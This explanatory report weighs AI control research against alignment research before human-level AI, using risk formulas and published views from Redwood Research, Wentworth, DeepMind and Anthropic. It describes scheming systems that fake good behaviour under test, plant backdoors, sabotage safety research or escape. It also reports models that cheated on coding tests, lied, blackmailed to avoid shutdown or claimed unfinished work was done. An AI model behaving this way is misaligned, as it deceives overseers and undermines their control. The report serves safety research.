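# Control tools or faster alignment research: how to divide effort before human-level AI

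## What is being traded off, and over what period?

The two main kinds of research on the safety of advanced AI draw on the same people. Alignment research tries to make an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend, so that people can trust the system without containing it. Control research prepares safeguards meant to prevent a catastrophe even if alignment fails and the system works against its developers. Both need to be done before AI systems do most AI research themselves, which may happen soon, though forecasts of the date differ by decades.

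Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and expects that in roughly two years it will have systems that can do most research work at about human level. It has to decide how many of the 100 should prepare safeguards and how many should work on alignment. If all of them work on alignment and run out of time, the company will be running thousands of copies of a system it cannot trust, with very few safeguards. Assigning everyone to safeguards may let the company use these first systems safely, but it may then face far more capable successors without knowing how to align them. Some staff could instead try to persuade governments and competitors to slow down, which would give everyone else more time.

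The head of the team needs to know the marginal value of each kind of work, which is the benefit of one more unit of effort given what is already being done. The next researcher could do more good on safeguards even if alignment is the more important problem overall, and the reverse is also possible.

### The terms

An AI company might use an AI system to write code for its own computing cluster. If the system is aligned and someone asks it to fix a failing test, it repairs the fault instead of deleting the test, even when nobody will check. Control does not rely on the system being aligned, so the company has an older, weaker model check each change, sends the most suspicious ones to a human, and keeps the system away from anything it could use to escape. In the AXRP podcast episode *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024), Greenblatt drew the same contrast, saying that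 a developer has to argue either that its models will not try to cause problems or that they would fail even if they tried as hard as they could.

Control researchers worry most about scheming, in which a misaligned system deliberately hides its aims from the people who test and oversee it. The coding system might be disposed to plant a backdoor in the cluster, yet write clean code for months because it cannot tell a test from real work. An aligned system would also write clean code, so the company cannot tell from that record alone which kind it has.

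The human-level period is when AI systems can do most research work about as well as people but are not yet far beyond human ability. Such a system can design an experiment, run it and write it up about as well as a good member of staff, and a colleague can still work out what it did within a few days. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive work. Even with months to study its code, a reviewer might not be able to explain it. "Human level" describes the quality of a system's work rather than its speed. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 post by Greenblatt and Stastny, allows that systems only as capable as top experts might run more than 30 times faster than people.

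Handoff is the point at which humans let AI systems manage further AI development and its safety. An AI company's system would then choose which successor to train, how to test it and when to release it. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, distinguishes between handing over trust and handing over decisions. People hand over trust when AI systems could do them serious harm and they rely on the systems not to. They hand over decisions when the systems in practice determine what happens, even if a human still signs off. A programmer who lets an AI assistant write most of a codebase, and who would never notice a planted vulnerability, has handed over trust on a small scale. If he also accepts every suggestion after a two-second glance, he has handed over decisions too.

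Control ends when a company hands over trust to its AIs, which may happen well before anyone hands over decisions to them. One reader of Kokotajlo's draft doubted that anybody will ever make a choice that feels like handing over trust. The reader noted that a company's employees could collectively wreck it, yet nobody says the shareholders handed trust over to them. The objection is fair, and a single handoff date is a simplification.

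Lead time is how long a developer or coalition can slow down before a less careful competitor catches up. If the nearest competitor is eight months behind, the developer can stop making its systems more capable and put everyone on safety work for eight months, at which point the two will be level.

### The order of events

Preparation comes first and has already begun. *The Checklist*, an essay written from inside the AI company Anthropic, divides safety work into chapters by how capable the strongest models are, and the first chapter is preparation. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough plan for a responsible company with a small lead, in which preparation lasts until AI triples the speed of the labour that goes into AI research and development. Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* ends preparation at about the same point. It advises a company to spend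 most of its safety resources before then on getting ready for later systems, since the ones it already has pose little extreme risk. The agreement between these plans is weaker evidence than it looks, because they come from a small circle of people who read and talk to one another.

The human-level period comes next, and the roadmap divides it into two parts. At first the company keeps making its systems more capable while it guards against them and learns to get good safety work out of them. Then it stops increasing their capability and spends most of its lead time at what this report will call the handoff threshold, the lowest capability at which a handoff would work if the systems were also aligned. It waits until then because more capable systems speed up safety research more, so a month of delay produces more research late in the period than early on.

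That plan depends heavily on control, because the systems grow more dangerous until they reach the threshold. The control ceiling is the highest capability at which control is still effective and practical. If the ceiling is above the handoff threshold, the company can do its alignment work with contained systems and hand off afterwards. Otherwise, it has to stop early with less capable help or go on without reliable safeguards. Control research is therefore useful within a control window, the range of capability in which systems could take over without control but not with it.

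After handoff, AI systems are in charge of the work through to superintelligence, and a company has to leave them some of its lead time. The Redwood Research post's guess is that, given a good start, they would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month. If that is right, a company eight months ahead could use about seven of those months before handoff.

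Other plans follow roughly the same order but allow more time. According to the interview summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo would prefer to start with strong control systems, use better training and a better understanding of models to produce honest systems at the level of top human experts, and then have vast numbers of them work on alignment.

### The original case for control

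In Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, Greenblatt and Shlegeris argue that a scheming system causes a catastrophe only if the developer fails at both alignment and control. Say there is a 30% chance that the system is scheming and a 20% chance that the safeguards would fail against a schemer. The risk is then 20% of 30%, or 6%. Halving either number cuts the risk to 3%, so the team of 100 should ask which one it can halve more easily in two years.

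(Those figures are invented for illustration.) Greenblatt and Shlegeris favoured control by a wide margin for models that scheme in the following eight years, and they wanted investment in it to be at least similar to investment in alignment. They gave two main reasons. The first is that controlling early systems needs no fundamental breakthrough, because it builds on existing methods such as monitoring, restricted access and human review. The second is that a developer can judge control by measuring what a system is able to do. Testers train the actual model to attack the actual safeguards as hard as it can, and count how often it succeeds before anyone catches it. Alignment has no comparable test, because a model that behaves well in front of testers may be doing so only because they are watching.

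The two acknowledge that these measurements are imprecise. If such a test put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming system below 1%, they would put the real figure at perhaps 5% to 20%, because the testers may have missed the best attack. They also expected control to require more resources over time, guessing that it might take 10% of a company's resources once AI assistance has the company working twice as fast.

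The argument also depends on the order in which AI systems gain abilities. Early systems that can greatly reduce the risk from their successors, probably by speeding up research about thirtyfold, will need broad knowledge and skill at planning and programming. Roughly the same abilities would make a system very dangerous if nobody guarded against it. But these early systems would not need to be far better than humans at hacking or persuasion, the abilities most likely to defeat safeguards. So there should be a period when systems are useful and dangerous but still controllable.

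This last step is the weakest, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris say it is the hardest to justify briefly. Their optimism came mostly from thinking through many cases, because their experiments at that point covered only a simple programming setting. The step also depends on having a weaker model that is certainly not scheming and can monitor the stronger one. The case weakens further if future systems reason at length in a form that people cannot read.

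### Why the limit makes this a question of timing

Greenblatt and Shlegeris never claimed that control would work for arbitrarily powerful AI. Control depends on work the developer can trust, done by humans and older models. As the capability gap between them and the newest system widens, the checks miss more and require more resources. At some point the developer needs systems that are not scheming.

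The value of safeguards therefore depends on what a company gets done while they hold. They far more than justify the effort spent on them if the company uses the human-level period to solve alignment or win a long pause, but they only postpone the problem, perhaps by months, if it builds the next system as fast as possible. The researcher John Wentworth starts from the same fact when he objects that most of the danger lies with the later systems.

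Plausible lengths for that period differ by a factor of several. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought that if developers push ahead at full speed, the first uncontrollable systems might arrive six months or a year after the first useful controllable ones. They considered that probably too short. They also expected the leading developers to be one to three years ahead of others who would impose serious risk from outside, and hoped the leaders would use that time to hold back.

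Some of their arithmetic also shows why early preparation matters. Suppose that making all earlier human research obsolete would take 30 years at the ordinary pace, and that setting up the safeguards takes three months. With AI that speeds up research thirtyfold, the total is one year and three months. With AI that speeds it up three-thousandfold, the research takes about four days, but the set-up still takes three months. Greenblatt and Shlegeris concluded that a far more dangerous system saves less time than one might think. The example also gives a reason to set up the safeguards beforehand, since faster research by AI doesn't shorten that step.

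### Four resources

Researchers are the most obvious resource, and they can switch areas to some extent. Someone who builds tests for scheming this year can work on monitoring next year. But learning a new area takes months, and a researcher-year spent on one project can't be recovered. If the period of human-level AI lasted six months, a company would mostly have to rely on the skills its staff already had.

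Money is easier to redirect, at least early on, because a funder can end one grant and start another within a few months. Late in the process money buys less, because trained people and advanced chips take time to produce at any price.

Clymer treats the world's total computing power as fixed over the critical months, but a developer can quickly reassign its own chips. Hardware that was training a larger model can run monitors or alignment experiments instead, and Clymer suggests that a company might at some point want to devote all its resources, including its computing power, to safety. Control and alignment compete with each other for chips, but they compete much more with work to make the systems more capable.

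Political influence is the hardest resource to exchange. It can't quickly be turned into more alignment researchers, but it can be used to obtain required safeguards, public money and computing power, or delay. Greenblatt and Shlegeris judged delay slightly harder to obtain than money or chips. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, would use influence mainly for delay. Its AI 2040 proposal, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, aims to put off superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research and forcing AI companies to be more open.

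Buying time means lengthening the period available for safety work before superintelligence. Contained AI systems might also help with this, for instance by designing ways for rival countries to verify that neither is cheating on an agreement. If someone obtains a month of delay, control researchers and alignment researchers each get the whole month.

### Work that serves both aims

Many of the 100 don't belong on just one side, because their work serves both alignment and control. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, could help researchers find out whether a system that passes its tests is pretending. It could also give a monitor better grounds for stopping an action. Researchers also build deliberately misaligned test models, called model organisms. An alignment researcher can use one to learn how a bad aim arises and whether training removes it, and a control researcher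 can use the same model to check whether safeguards catch it.

The overlap between control and alignment research has limits. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would not count interpretability in a control test, because a determined tester could build a model whose inner workings mislead the interpretability tool. They think control has to hold without interpretability, and they treat anything it adds as a bonus. They are much more willing to borrow research on overseeing AI work that humans find hard to check. That research began largely as alignment research, and it would have to be adapted to systems that may be colluding.

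Google DeepMind plans for both. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two lines of defence. The first is to train an aligned model, partly by having AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. The second is to limit the damage if that fails, by treating the model much as a security department treats an employee who might be a spy. Interpretability supports both lines, although Shah and colleagues thought it was still too immature for the uses they most wanted. They also describe how the two lines can conflict. If developers train a system on its monitor's verdicts, it may learn to hide bad behaviour, making the monitor less reliable.

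In its 2025 plan, Google DeepMind found it plausible that powerful systems would arrive by 2030, so it favoured measures that a company could quickly add to its existing training process, while still supporting some slower research. The plan covers systems up to about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work, on the assumption that capabilities will rise gradually enough for developers to see the next stage coming. In June 2026 the company published a roadmap for controlling the AI it uses inside Google (Google DeepMind, 2026). Rohin Shah, who leads its alignment team, still called alignment the first line of defence in Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), and described the new work as a way to limit harm if alignment fails.

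## If the danger comes in two stages, where does an extra unit of effort help most?

Greenblatt and Shlegeris based their case for control on the first systems that are both useful and dangerous. John Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, accepts much of what they say about those systems. But he argues that the systems account for only a small share of the total risk, so even controlling them perfectly would leave most of the danger in place.

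### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth starts with a deliberately simple picture in which early transformative AI, meaning the systems of the human-level period, comes first and superintelligence follows. He thinks superintelligence will very probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone first solves technical problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. The main hope for the early systems is that they will help solve those problems.

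Wentworth argues that control research deals only with scheming in early systems, so at best it removes the risk that those systems scheme and get away with it. He thinks 2% to 20% is a sensible estimate of that risk. He has heard many researchers give the same range for the total risk of doom, and he thinks their estimates leave out most of it.

In the scenario he considers most typical, a company asks its early AI systems how to align a superintelligence, accepts a wrong answer that looks right, and goes ahead. In other versions, the company never asks, or its leaders want only the appearance of safety work, or the alignment team finds a real solution but a large, clumsy organisation implements a simplified form that fails. Even perfect safeguards against scheming would not prevent these failures, because none of them involves an AI betraying anyone.

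Wentworth grants that there will probably be more than two steps between early systems and superintelligence, but he doesn't think this helps. Each generation would have to solve the alignment problems of the next, so people would need the first generation to start a chain of correct solutions.

### The formula and a worked example

Wentworth's post gives no figure for the danger from superintelligence. One commenter liked the model, wanted numbers in it and made some up. Call the probability of catastrophe in the early stage r1, and the probability of catastrophe in the late stage, for a world that got through the early one, r2. Then

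P(survival) = (1 − r1)(1 − r2).

The commenter set the early risk at 10% and the late risk at 99%, so the chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%. If a billion dollars spent on control cut the early risk to 5%, the chance of survival would rise to 0.95%. If the same billion were spent on alignment instead and cut the late risk to 98%, the chance would rise to 1.8%. The gain from alignment would be 0.9 percentage points, 18 times the 0.05-point gain from control.

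The commenter assumed that equal spending raises the log-odds of survival (the logarithm of the odds) by an equal amount, which is why a billion dollars buys five points of safety in one stage and one point in the other. Going from a 90% to a 95% chance of survival changes the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, and going from 1% to 2% changes them from 1:99 to 2:98. The odds roughly double in both cases, so the log-odds rise by about the same amount. In effect, the commenter is guessing that moving from 1% to 2% is about as hard as moving from 90% to 95%.

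The commenter concluded that spending on either was excellent value given the stakes, so the model was no argument against control research. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks control deserves no money, but it doesn't help the head of a team of 100 decide where to put the next researcher, who can't work on both. If those inputs were right, that researcher should work on alignment.

### A general rule

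The commenter's example is one case of a simple rule. (The derivation is this report's own, as are the other calculations in this section except where the text credits someone else.)

Write s for the chance of surviving a stage, so that s = 1 − r, and L for the log-odds, so that L = ln(s / (1 − s)). A small increase dL in the log-odds raises s by s(1 − s)dL, which is the same as s × r × dL. As a proportion of s, the gain is r × dL. Overall survival is the product of the two stages' survival chances, so raising either one by some proportion raises the product by that proportion too. A unit of effort on the early stage is therefore worth r1 × dL, a unit on the late stage is worth r2 × dL, and

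marginal value of early-stage effort : marginal value of late-stage effort = r1 : r2.

Extra effort gains little at a stage that is already nearly safe. With the commenter's inputs, the ratio of gains is 10 to 99, or about one to ten. The worked example gave one to 18 because doubling the odds is a large step, and large steps favour the riskier stage even more. (For an exact doubling, the proportional gain is r / (2 − r).) Adding one researcher to a team of 100 is a small step, so one to ten is the better figure for deciding where that researcher should work.

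The ratio changes as the work succeeds. If the late risk starts at 99% and the early risk at 10%, the odds of avoiding the late danger must double nearly ten times before the two risks are equal. At the commenter's price per doubling, roughly the first ten billion dollars should all go to alignment, and the next dollar would do as much good on control only after that.

If the early risk is instead 20% and the late risk is 30%, the rule gives a ratio of two to three, and less than one doubling would close the gap. Alignment still comes out ahead, but the margin is small enough that practical considerations could outweigh it, such as who is available to hire or which team already has a good project under way.

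Control also does far more good in absolute terms under these milder inputs. Doubling the early-stage odds adds about six percentage points to overall survival, over a hundred times what it added before, although the early risk is only twice as high. Surviving the early stage helps little if people will almost certainly die in the late one, so progress on alignment makes each unit of control work more valuable.

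### Which inputs are reasonable?

Nobody has measured either risk, but some published guesses are more careful than the commenter's. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* estimates the risk from early systems if a company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. Systems that triple the pace of AI research and development would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The estimate rises to about 5% for systems that multiply the pace by ten, and to 25% for systems only just able to automate the work completely. The post describes these numbers as very uncertain.

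They differ by a factor of a hundred, so the early risk depends heavily on where the early stage ends. A company that can hand off to its systems well before full automation faces a much smaller r1 than one that must reach full automation first.

The figures also assume that nobody is working on the problem. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* identifies an unstated assumption in that roadmap that existential risk before the handoff threshold is relatively low, given the expected control techniques. Someone who put that low number into the formula might conclude that control is hardly worth doing, even though control is part of the reason the number is low. The head of the team needs to know the risk that remains after the work already planned to decide where the next researcher goes, while a funder deciding whether the field should exist needs to know the risk without it.

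Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the total risk of AI takeover across both stages at from 7% under his most demanding plan to 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Even 75% is far below the 99.1% total in the commenter's example. He doesn't divide his totals between stages, but if the early stage contributes the full 25% from the Redwood Research estimate, a 75% total implies a late risk of about 67% for a world that survives the early stage.

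| Early risk (r1) | Late risk (r2) | Survival now | If early-stage odds double | If late-stage odds double | Marginal ratio, early to late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% | 1 : 9.9 |
| 25% | 67% | 25% | 29% | 38% | 1 : 2.7 |
| 20% | 30% | 56% | 62% | 66% | 1 : 1.5 |

Extra effort helps more in the late stage in every row. This would reverse only if the early risk were larger than the late risk, and some people hold roughly that view. One commenter on Wentworth's post denied that early systems need to solve the alignment of superintelligence. The commenter thought they only need to help build successors at least as trustworthy as humans, which is notably easier, and that those successors can do the rest. Redwood Research is similarly optimistic about what follows a good handoff. If the late stage begins at that handoff, its risk is below 10% by Redwood's guess,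 and most of the danger lies in reaching the handoff.

But much of the work of getting there is alignment work. The rule compares stages, and control and alignment don't correspond exactly to those stages. Either can lower the early risk, as in Greenblatt and Shlegeris's original argument, so a high r1 is a reason to work on early systems but doesn't by itself determine whether that work should be control or alignment.

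### Is a unit of effort equally effective in both stages?

The rule assumes that one researcher shifts the log-odds by the same amount in either stage. If control is easier to advance, its side of the ratio grows in proportion. For the two sides to be equal, control would have to be about ten times as tractable as alignment in the first row of the table, but only one and a half times as tractable in the last.

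Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, thinks control is much easier than alignment. *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* points out that security professionals already know a lot about stopping insiders from stealing data, and that a control researcher can test a plan against an assumed adversary without first settling what deception is. Xu compares a developer that relies on alignment alone to a hedge fund that hires loyal people and then lets them take its trading strategies home on a USB stick. He wants researchers to change fields until one more person would reduce the risk equally in either. His naive guess was that this would split his readers about evenly between the two fields, so he gave a typical alignment researcher among them roughly a 45% chance of doing more good in control.

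Xu offers no calculation for the even split, which would be hard to defend if the late risk were 99%, unless control is many times easier. *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* takes the opposite side overall, but calls it "a bit more ambiguous" which field has the better ideas left to try. These are all informed impressions, and they could support a twofold difference between the fields more readily than a tenfold one.

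The choice of log-odds also matters. If a unit of effort instead removed the same fraction of whatever risk is left, the commenter's inputs would make alignment worth about 890 times as much as control. If it raised each stage's chance of survival by the same proportion, the two would be worth the same. With risks of 20% and 30%, those two assumptions give ratios of 1.7 to one and one to one, so the choice makes little difference. A near-certain late risk produces an extreme ratio largely because of an assumption about how effort reduces risk, and nobody has evidence for that assumption at such extremes.

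Wentworth's own views weaken the case for moving people from control to alignment. He thinks most alignment work on current models is unlikely to carry over even to somewhat different systems, let alone superintelligence. One critic asked why he had singled out control when the failures he listed also threatened the rest of technical safety research. Wentworth agreed that several other fields have the same problems to some extent, but he put off discussing them. A researcher who leaves control lowers the late risk only if the new work bears on superintelligence, and if the chance of that is one in ten, it cancels alignment's tenfold advantage.

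### Does the early stage change the late one?

The formula is correct by definition, because r2 is the risk for a world that has survived the early stage. The assumption that control lowers r1 without changing r2 is doubtful.

Shlegeris's main reply to Wentworth's post is about this step. He wrote that stopping early schemers from escaping, or from sabotaging research on a massive scale, seems robustly good for reducing AI risk. An escaped system might, for example, push developers into building a superintelligence they can't control when they would otherwise have waited. Other commenters suggested that a stolen or escaped model could help someone start a race, that a hidden copy could improve itself on the company's own computers, or that a system could deliberately spoil an interpretability experiment. People would survive each of these at first but enter the late stage in a worse position.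 One commenter argued that even if the odds of aligning superintelligence are poor, they are surely poorer when the systems doing the research can deceive their users with impunity.

Suppose, to take an invented figure, that schemers have quietly ruined the safety research in 30% of the worlds that survive the early stage, and that nobody survives the late stage when this happens. Control can prevent this sabotage as well as outright catastrophe, so both count towards the early risk. If the risk of early catastrophe is 20%, the chance of getting through the early stage with sound research is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, which makes the effective early risk 44%. If the late risk is still 30% when the research is sound, control is now ahead by about one and a half to one. With the commenter's pessimistic inputs, the effective early risk is 37% and the late risk is 99%, so alignment still leads by almost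 three to one.

Control might also make the late stage worse. Several critics argued that companies would use well-controlled systems to speed up work on superintelligence at least as much as work on alignment. Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to anything that gives developers more options, though he acknowledged that this doesn't make it wrong. A more specific defence is that control research only recovers work that scheming AIs would otherwise have sabotaged, and that they may find safety research easier to sabotage because capabilities progress is easier to measure. Another participant doubted that schemers would target safety research specifically, since a later superintelligence could wipe them out along with humanity. Both sides gave plausible arguments but no evidence to settle the question.

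If early systems scheme, alignment is probably also hard. One commenter who takes scheming seriously made much the same point, saying that if good behaviour doesn't come by default in systems that outperform top experts, scheming is a large part of what could go wrong. Control would then help mostly in worlds where people are likely to fail later anyway, which favours putting extra effort into alignment.

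Suppose an easy world and a hard world are equally likely. In the easy world, the early risk is zero and the late risk is 10%. In the hard world, they are 40% and 50%. The average risks are still 20% and 30%, as before, but adding up the marginal values from each world lowers the ratio of control's value to alignment's from 2:3 to 1:2.

### Where the disagreement stands

Shlegeris called the post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but he didn't accept it as a reason to give control less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He thought control techniques would probably still reduce risk from "moderately superintelligent" systems. If so, control lowers the risk at several steps of Wentworth's longer chain, and under the rule its value is the sum of the remaining risks at those steps. The same is true of interpretability and any other work that helps in both stages.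 He hadn't justified a number for the importance of scheming, partly because that would require forecasting in detail how powerful AI will develop.

Giving control 20% of the total effort is consistent with the rule, because the first few people in a neglected field usually find the easiest problems. Control could deserve that share even if the next researcher should go to alignment. Another commenter, who rated control as less useful than alignment but about as cost-effective, said they would favour cutting control if it took 67% of the field's effort.

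In the same exchange, Wentworth explained why he puts the early risk so low. One reply objected that his position seemed to require not caring whether huge numbers of systems as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann were scheming. He answered that this situation would probably never arise. The critical systems might arrive before there are huge numbers of such minds, reading a system's written reasoning might be enough to catch it scheming, or schemers might fail because they don't fully cooperate with each other. He thought these possibilities together were far more probable than the standard scheming scenario.

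Observations of recent systems fit Wentworth's ordering so far. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes systems that oversell sloppy work and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. One participant in the discussion of that post agreed that current systems are very unlikely to be scheming. But Wentworth needs the ordering to hold for systems that can automate research, and Redwood Research's estimates rise a hundredfold by that point, partly because it expects more capable systems to do more of their reasoning where nobody can read it.

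About eight months after the original exchange, Wentworth said that the argument had stopped at a crux. He expects scheming in early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, Shlegeris expects the opposite, and neither had argued the point at length. The head of the team therefore has to estimate the early risk without much help from either of them, and the estimate should include quiet sabotage as well as outright catastrophe. If the total is a few per cent, almost every additional researcher should work on the late stage. If it is closer to 40%, there is a strong case for assigning the next hire to control, unless the late risk is close to certain.

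## How long might alignment take?

Alignment research lowers the late risk only if it succeeds before superintelligence arrives. Published guesses about how long it will take range from a few years to several decades. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement, and some arises because people mean different things by "solving alignment".

### Three finishing lines

The nearest goal is a system aligned enough to do useful work. If a company asks it to run an experiment, it makes an honest attempt, and staff can read enough of its work to catch most of its mistakes. The company keeps its safeguards on.

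A system that is safe to hand off to has to meet a higher standard, because people will act on its answers without being able to check them. In a reply to *The Checklist*, Greenblatt described the steps leading to that point. Systems as capable as top human experts would first work under control. The developer would then rule out serious hidden misalignment and could relax the safeguards. Only later would people have good reason to defer to the systems on everything. Such deference requires the systems to have good judgement as well as good intentions, since an honest system can still give bad advice on a question whose answers nobody knows how to assess. Greenblatt suggested testing judgement with problems that are normally very hard to check but that the testers understand well, perhaps in string theory. He expected hidden misalignment to be a harder obstacle than poor judgement.

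The most distant goal is an alignment method that scales to superintelligence, meaning it still works on systems far more capable than the people who designed it. The AI systems that take over alignment research at handoff can look for such a method.

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* shows how much the time needed depends on the goal. It argues that developers can probably align early human-level systems without a deep breakthrough, by training a model, auditing it with half a dozen largely independent methods, and going back to retrain whenever an audit finds a warning sign. But it also says that a definitive solution, which would let a developer be confident that its training had worked, "could easily take many years".

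### How long people expect it to take

In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years, until mid-2027, to solve alignment for superintelligence. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the plan of the team that Leike and Ilya Sutskever led there, which was to build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human level and then use it to solve the problem.

Kokotajlo is also thinking of superintelligence, but he doesn't expect to get there on a fixed schedule. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says alignment is probably solvable with enough time. He thinks a few months would probably not be enough even with expert-level AI help, and he expects the work to take more than a year. If only humans did the research, he thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times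 faster than people, could finish in a few years.

He gives several reasons to expect alignment to be slow. Scheming could go unnoticed until it was too late to correct, so developers can't rely on quick trial and error. They will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. Safety measures may also require extra computation, which would make training take longer.

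In his reply to *The Checklist*, Greenblatt asked for a delay of perhaps at least five years between AI that can replace human researchers and AI that is far smarter than any human. He wanted more than three years to remain once people had systems they could defer to, so that those systems could decide how to use the time. They might study how to align superintelligence, find ways to stall for longer, or develop a different kind of AI. The five years is therefore more a precaution than a forecast of how long the research will take, which helps explain his later guess, in the Redwood Research post on handoff, that a month would probably be enough. Greenblatt had no timetable for reaching the handoff itself. When a reader asked how he would achieve even the imperfect alignment it requires, he said nobody had amazing proposals and the main plan was to do a huge amount of research with AI help.

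The longest estimates come from people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international treaty to halt the race to superintelligence. In an online debate about that treaty, participants discussed a pause of about 30 years. One defender explained that MIRI wants someone to build superintelligence eventually, but only after much more careful work and after scientists have found ways to enhance human intelligence. Supporters of a long halt tend to think that any AI able to do the hard parts of the research would already be too dangerous to trust. They and Kokotajlo agree that unaided humans would need a very long time, but they disagree about whether AI can safely shorten it.

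A number of years also means little unless we know how hard people will work on safety during that time. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Greenblatt as saying the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". Ten years in which companies devote most of their effort to making systems more capable could achieve less than two years of concentrated safety work.

Ideally, a planner would know how the chance of success depends on the amount of lead time spent. One member of the group that wrote Plan A, the slowdown proposed in AI 2040, once said the group was trying to survey researchers it respected on that question. That member expected the chance of success to be substantially higher with years or decades of lead time than with none. The group does not appear to have published any results.

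### Does the problem look solvable?

Two alignment researchers at Anthropic published assessments a few months apart. Jan Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that he had never been so optimistic, mainly because models had improved so quickly during 2025. Companies had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Several early models trained this way cheated on coding tests or lied, and most of them would blackmail people to avoid a shutdown. Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo, but by his own account later events did not bear it out.

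Anthropic measures alignment mainly with an automated audit. One AI system receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to draw the model under test into bad behaviour, and another scores the transcript. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, did much better than Anthropic's models from May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.5. Simple fixes often worked. For example, after Anthropic added some training data aimed at blackmail and similar behaviour, the measured rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero and stayed there.

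Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models produce. He considers aligning superintelligence an unsolved and possibly extremely difficult problem, but he doesn't think humans have to solve it directly. In his view, they need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trusted to do it well, and they can judge its work because it is in their own field.

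Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) also describes current models as fairly well aligned. He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to P versus NP, an open question in computer science. If developers only had to train away easily detected bad behaviour, alignment would be no harder than the steam engine. Hubinger thinks it could still be as hard as Apollo, because developers mostly haven't encountered the hard parts yet.

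In early 2024 he had put numbers on three ways in which training might lead to catastrophe:

- Teaching a large model to predict text might be enough to make it misaligned. He gave this 5% to 10% and has since lowered it to between 1% and 5%.
- Reward training might bring out a misaligned character from among the many that a model can imitate. He gave this 10% to 15%. Developers have seen it happen, but only in models that were bad at hiding it and often wrote their intentions down.
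- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, might reward a system for gathering money and power. Such a system would have a reason to fake good behaviour to protect its aims. He gave this 20% to 25%, and it still worries him most.

Developers had done little of that last kind of training when he wrote, so their failure to find the problem is weak evidence that it won't appear.

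Leike and Hubinger disagree mainly about who will have to solve the hard problems, and less about the evidence. Hubinger calls having AI systems do alignment research a very good plan, but he expects automation to come gradually, so that humans still have to do much of the work when the hard problems arrive. He also expects people who haven't worked on those problems to struggle to direct the AI researchers or judge their results, and warns that a race may leave too little time at the end. His most important objection is that making an AI researcher trustworthy may require solving some of the hard problems first. A safe handoff would then depend on some of the work that Leike hopes to leave until afterwards, and it could be much further away than the progress of 2025 suggests.

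### Why more staff may not bring the end much closer

A team can divide some research among many people and do it at once. Other research is serial, which means it has to wait for an earlier result, for one person's understanding to mature, or for a model that doesn't exist yet.

Suppose a team wants to know whether training a model to run a business makes it deceptive, and whether a proposed remedy works. (The numbers are invented.) Training the model takes three months. Looking for hidden aims and designing the remedy takes 360 person-months, which the team can divide as it likes. Training the model again with the remedy takes another three months. With n people, the project takes

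6 + 360/n months.

A team of 30 would finish in 18 months, and a team of 90 would finish in ten. The two training runs together take six months regardless of team size, so tripling the staff doesn't cut the total time to a third, and no team could finish in less than six months.

Nate Soares of MIRI applied the same reasoning to the whole field in *A note about differential technological development*. In his simplified model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years from start to finish. Forty researchers could finish in 25 years, with four on the long projects and 36 on the rest, but 120 researchers would still need 25 years. Soares concluded that if human-level AI were 26 years away, research that brought it two years closer would be fatal, even if that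 research also completed all the divisible work.

Soares's examples of serial work are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* repeats them while asking whether researchers could divide such work after all. Soares also suspects that adding talented alignment researchers doesn't speed up the work in the usual way, because each new one with a strong vision starts in a new direction instead of helping to finish an existing one. One commenter thought this did little harm, because if a few approaches are far better than the rest, more independent attempts make it more likely that somebody finds one. The commenter agreed, though, that each attempt might need a minimum number of years.

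Nobody has shown that alignment includes a project that takes 25 years. The improvements Leike describes took months, but they brought researchers closer to systems that can do useful work, while Soares is concerned with what superintelligence requires. Another reply to Soares argued that the most important years fall between when people understand the basic shape of the technology and when it reaches strong superintelligence. On that view, much of the serial work could not have started long ago, because nobody knew what kind of system to study. Hubinger's main worry is a current example, since he thinks researchers can only now build test models that show what long real-world tasks do to a system's aims.

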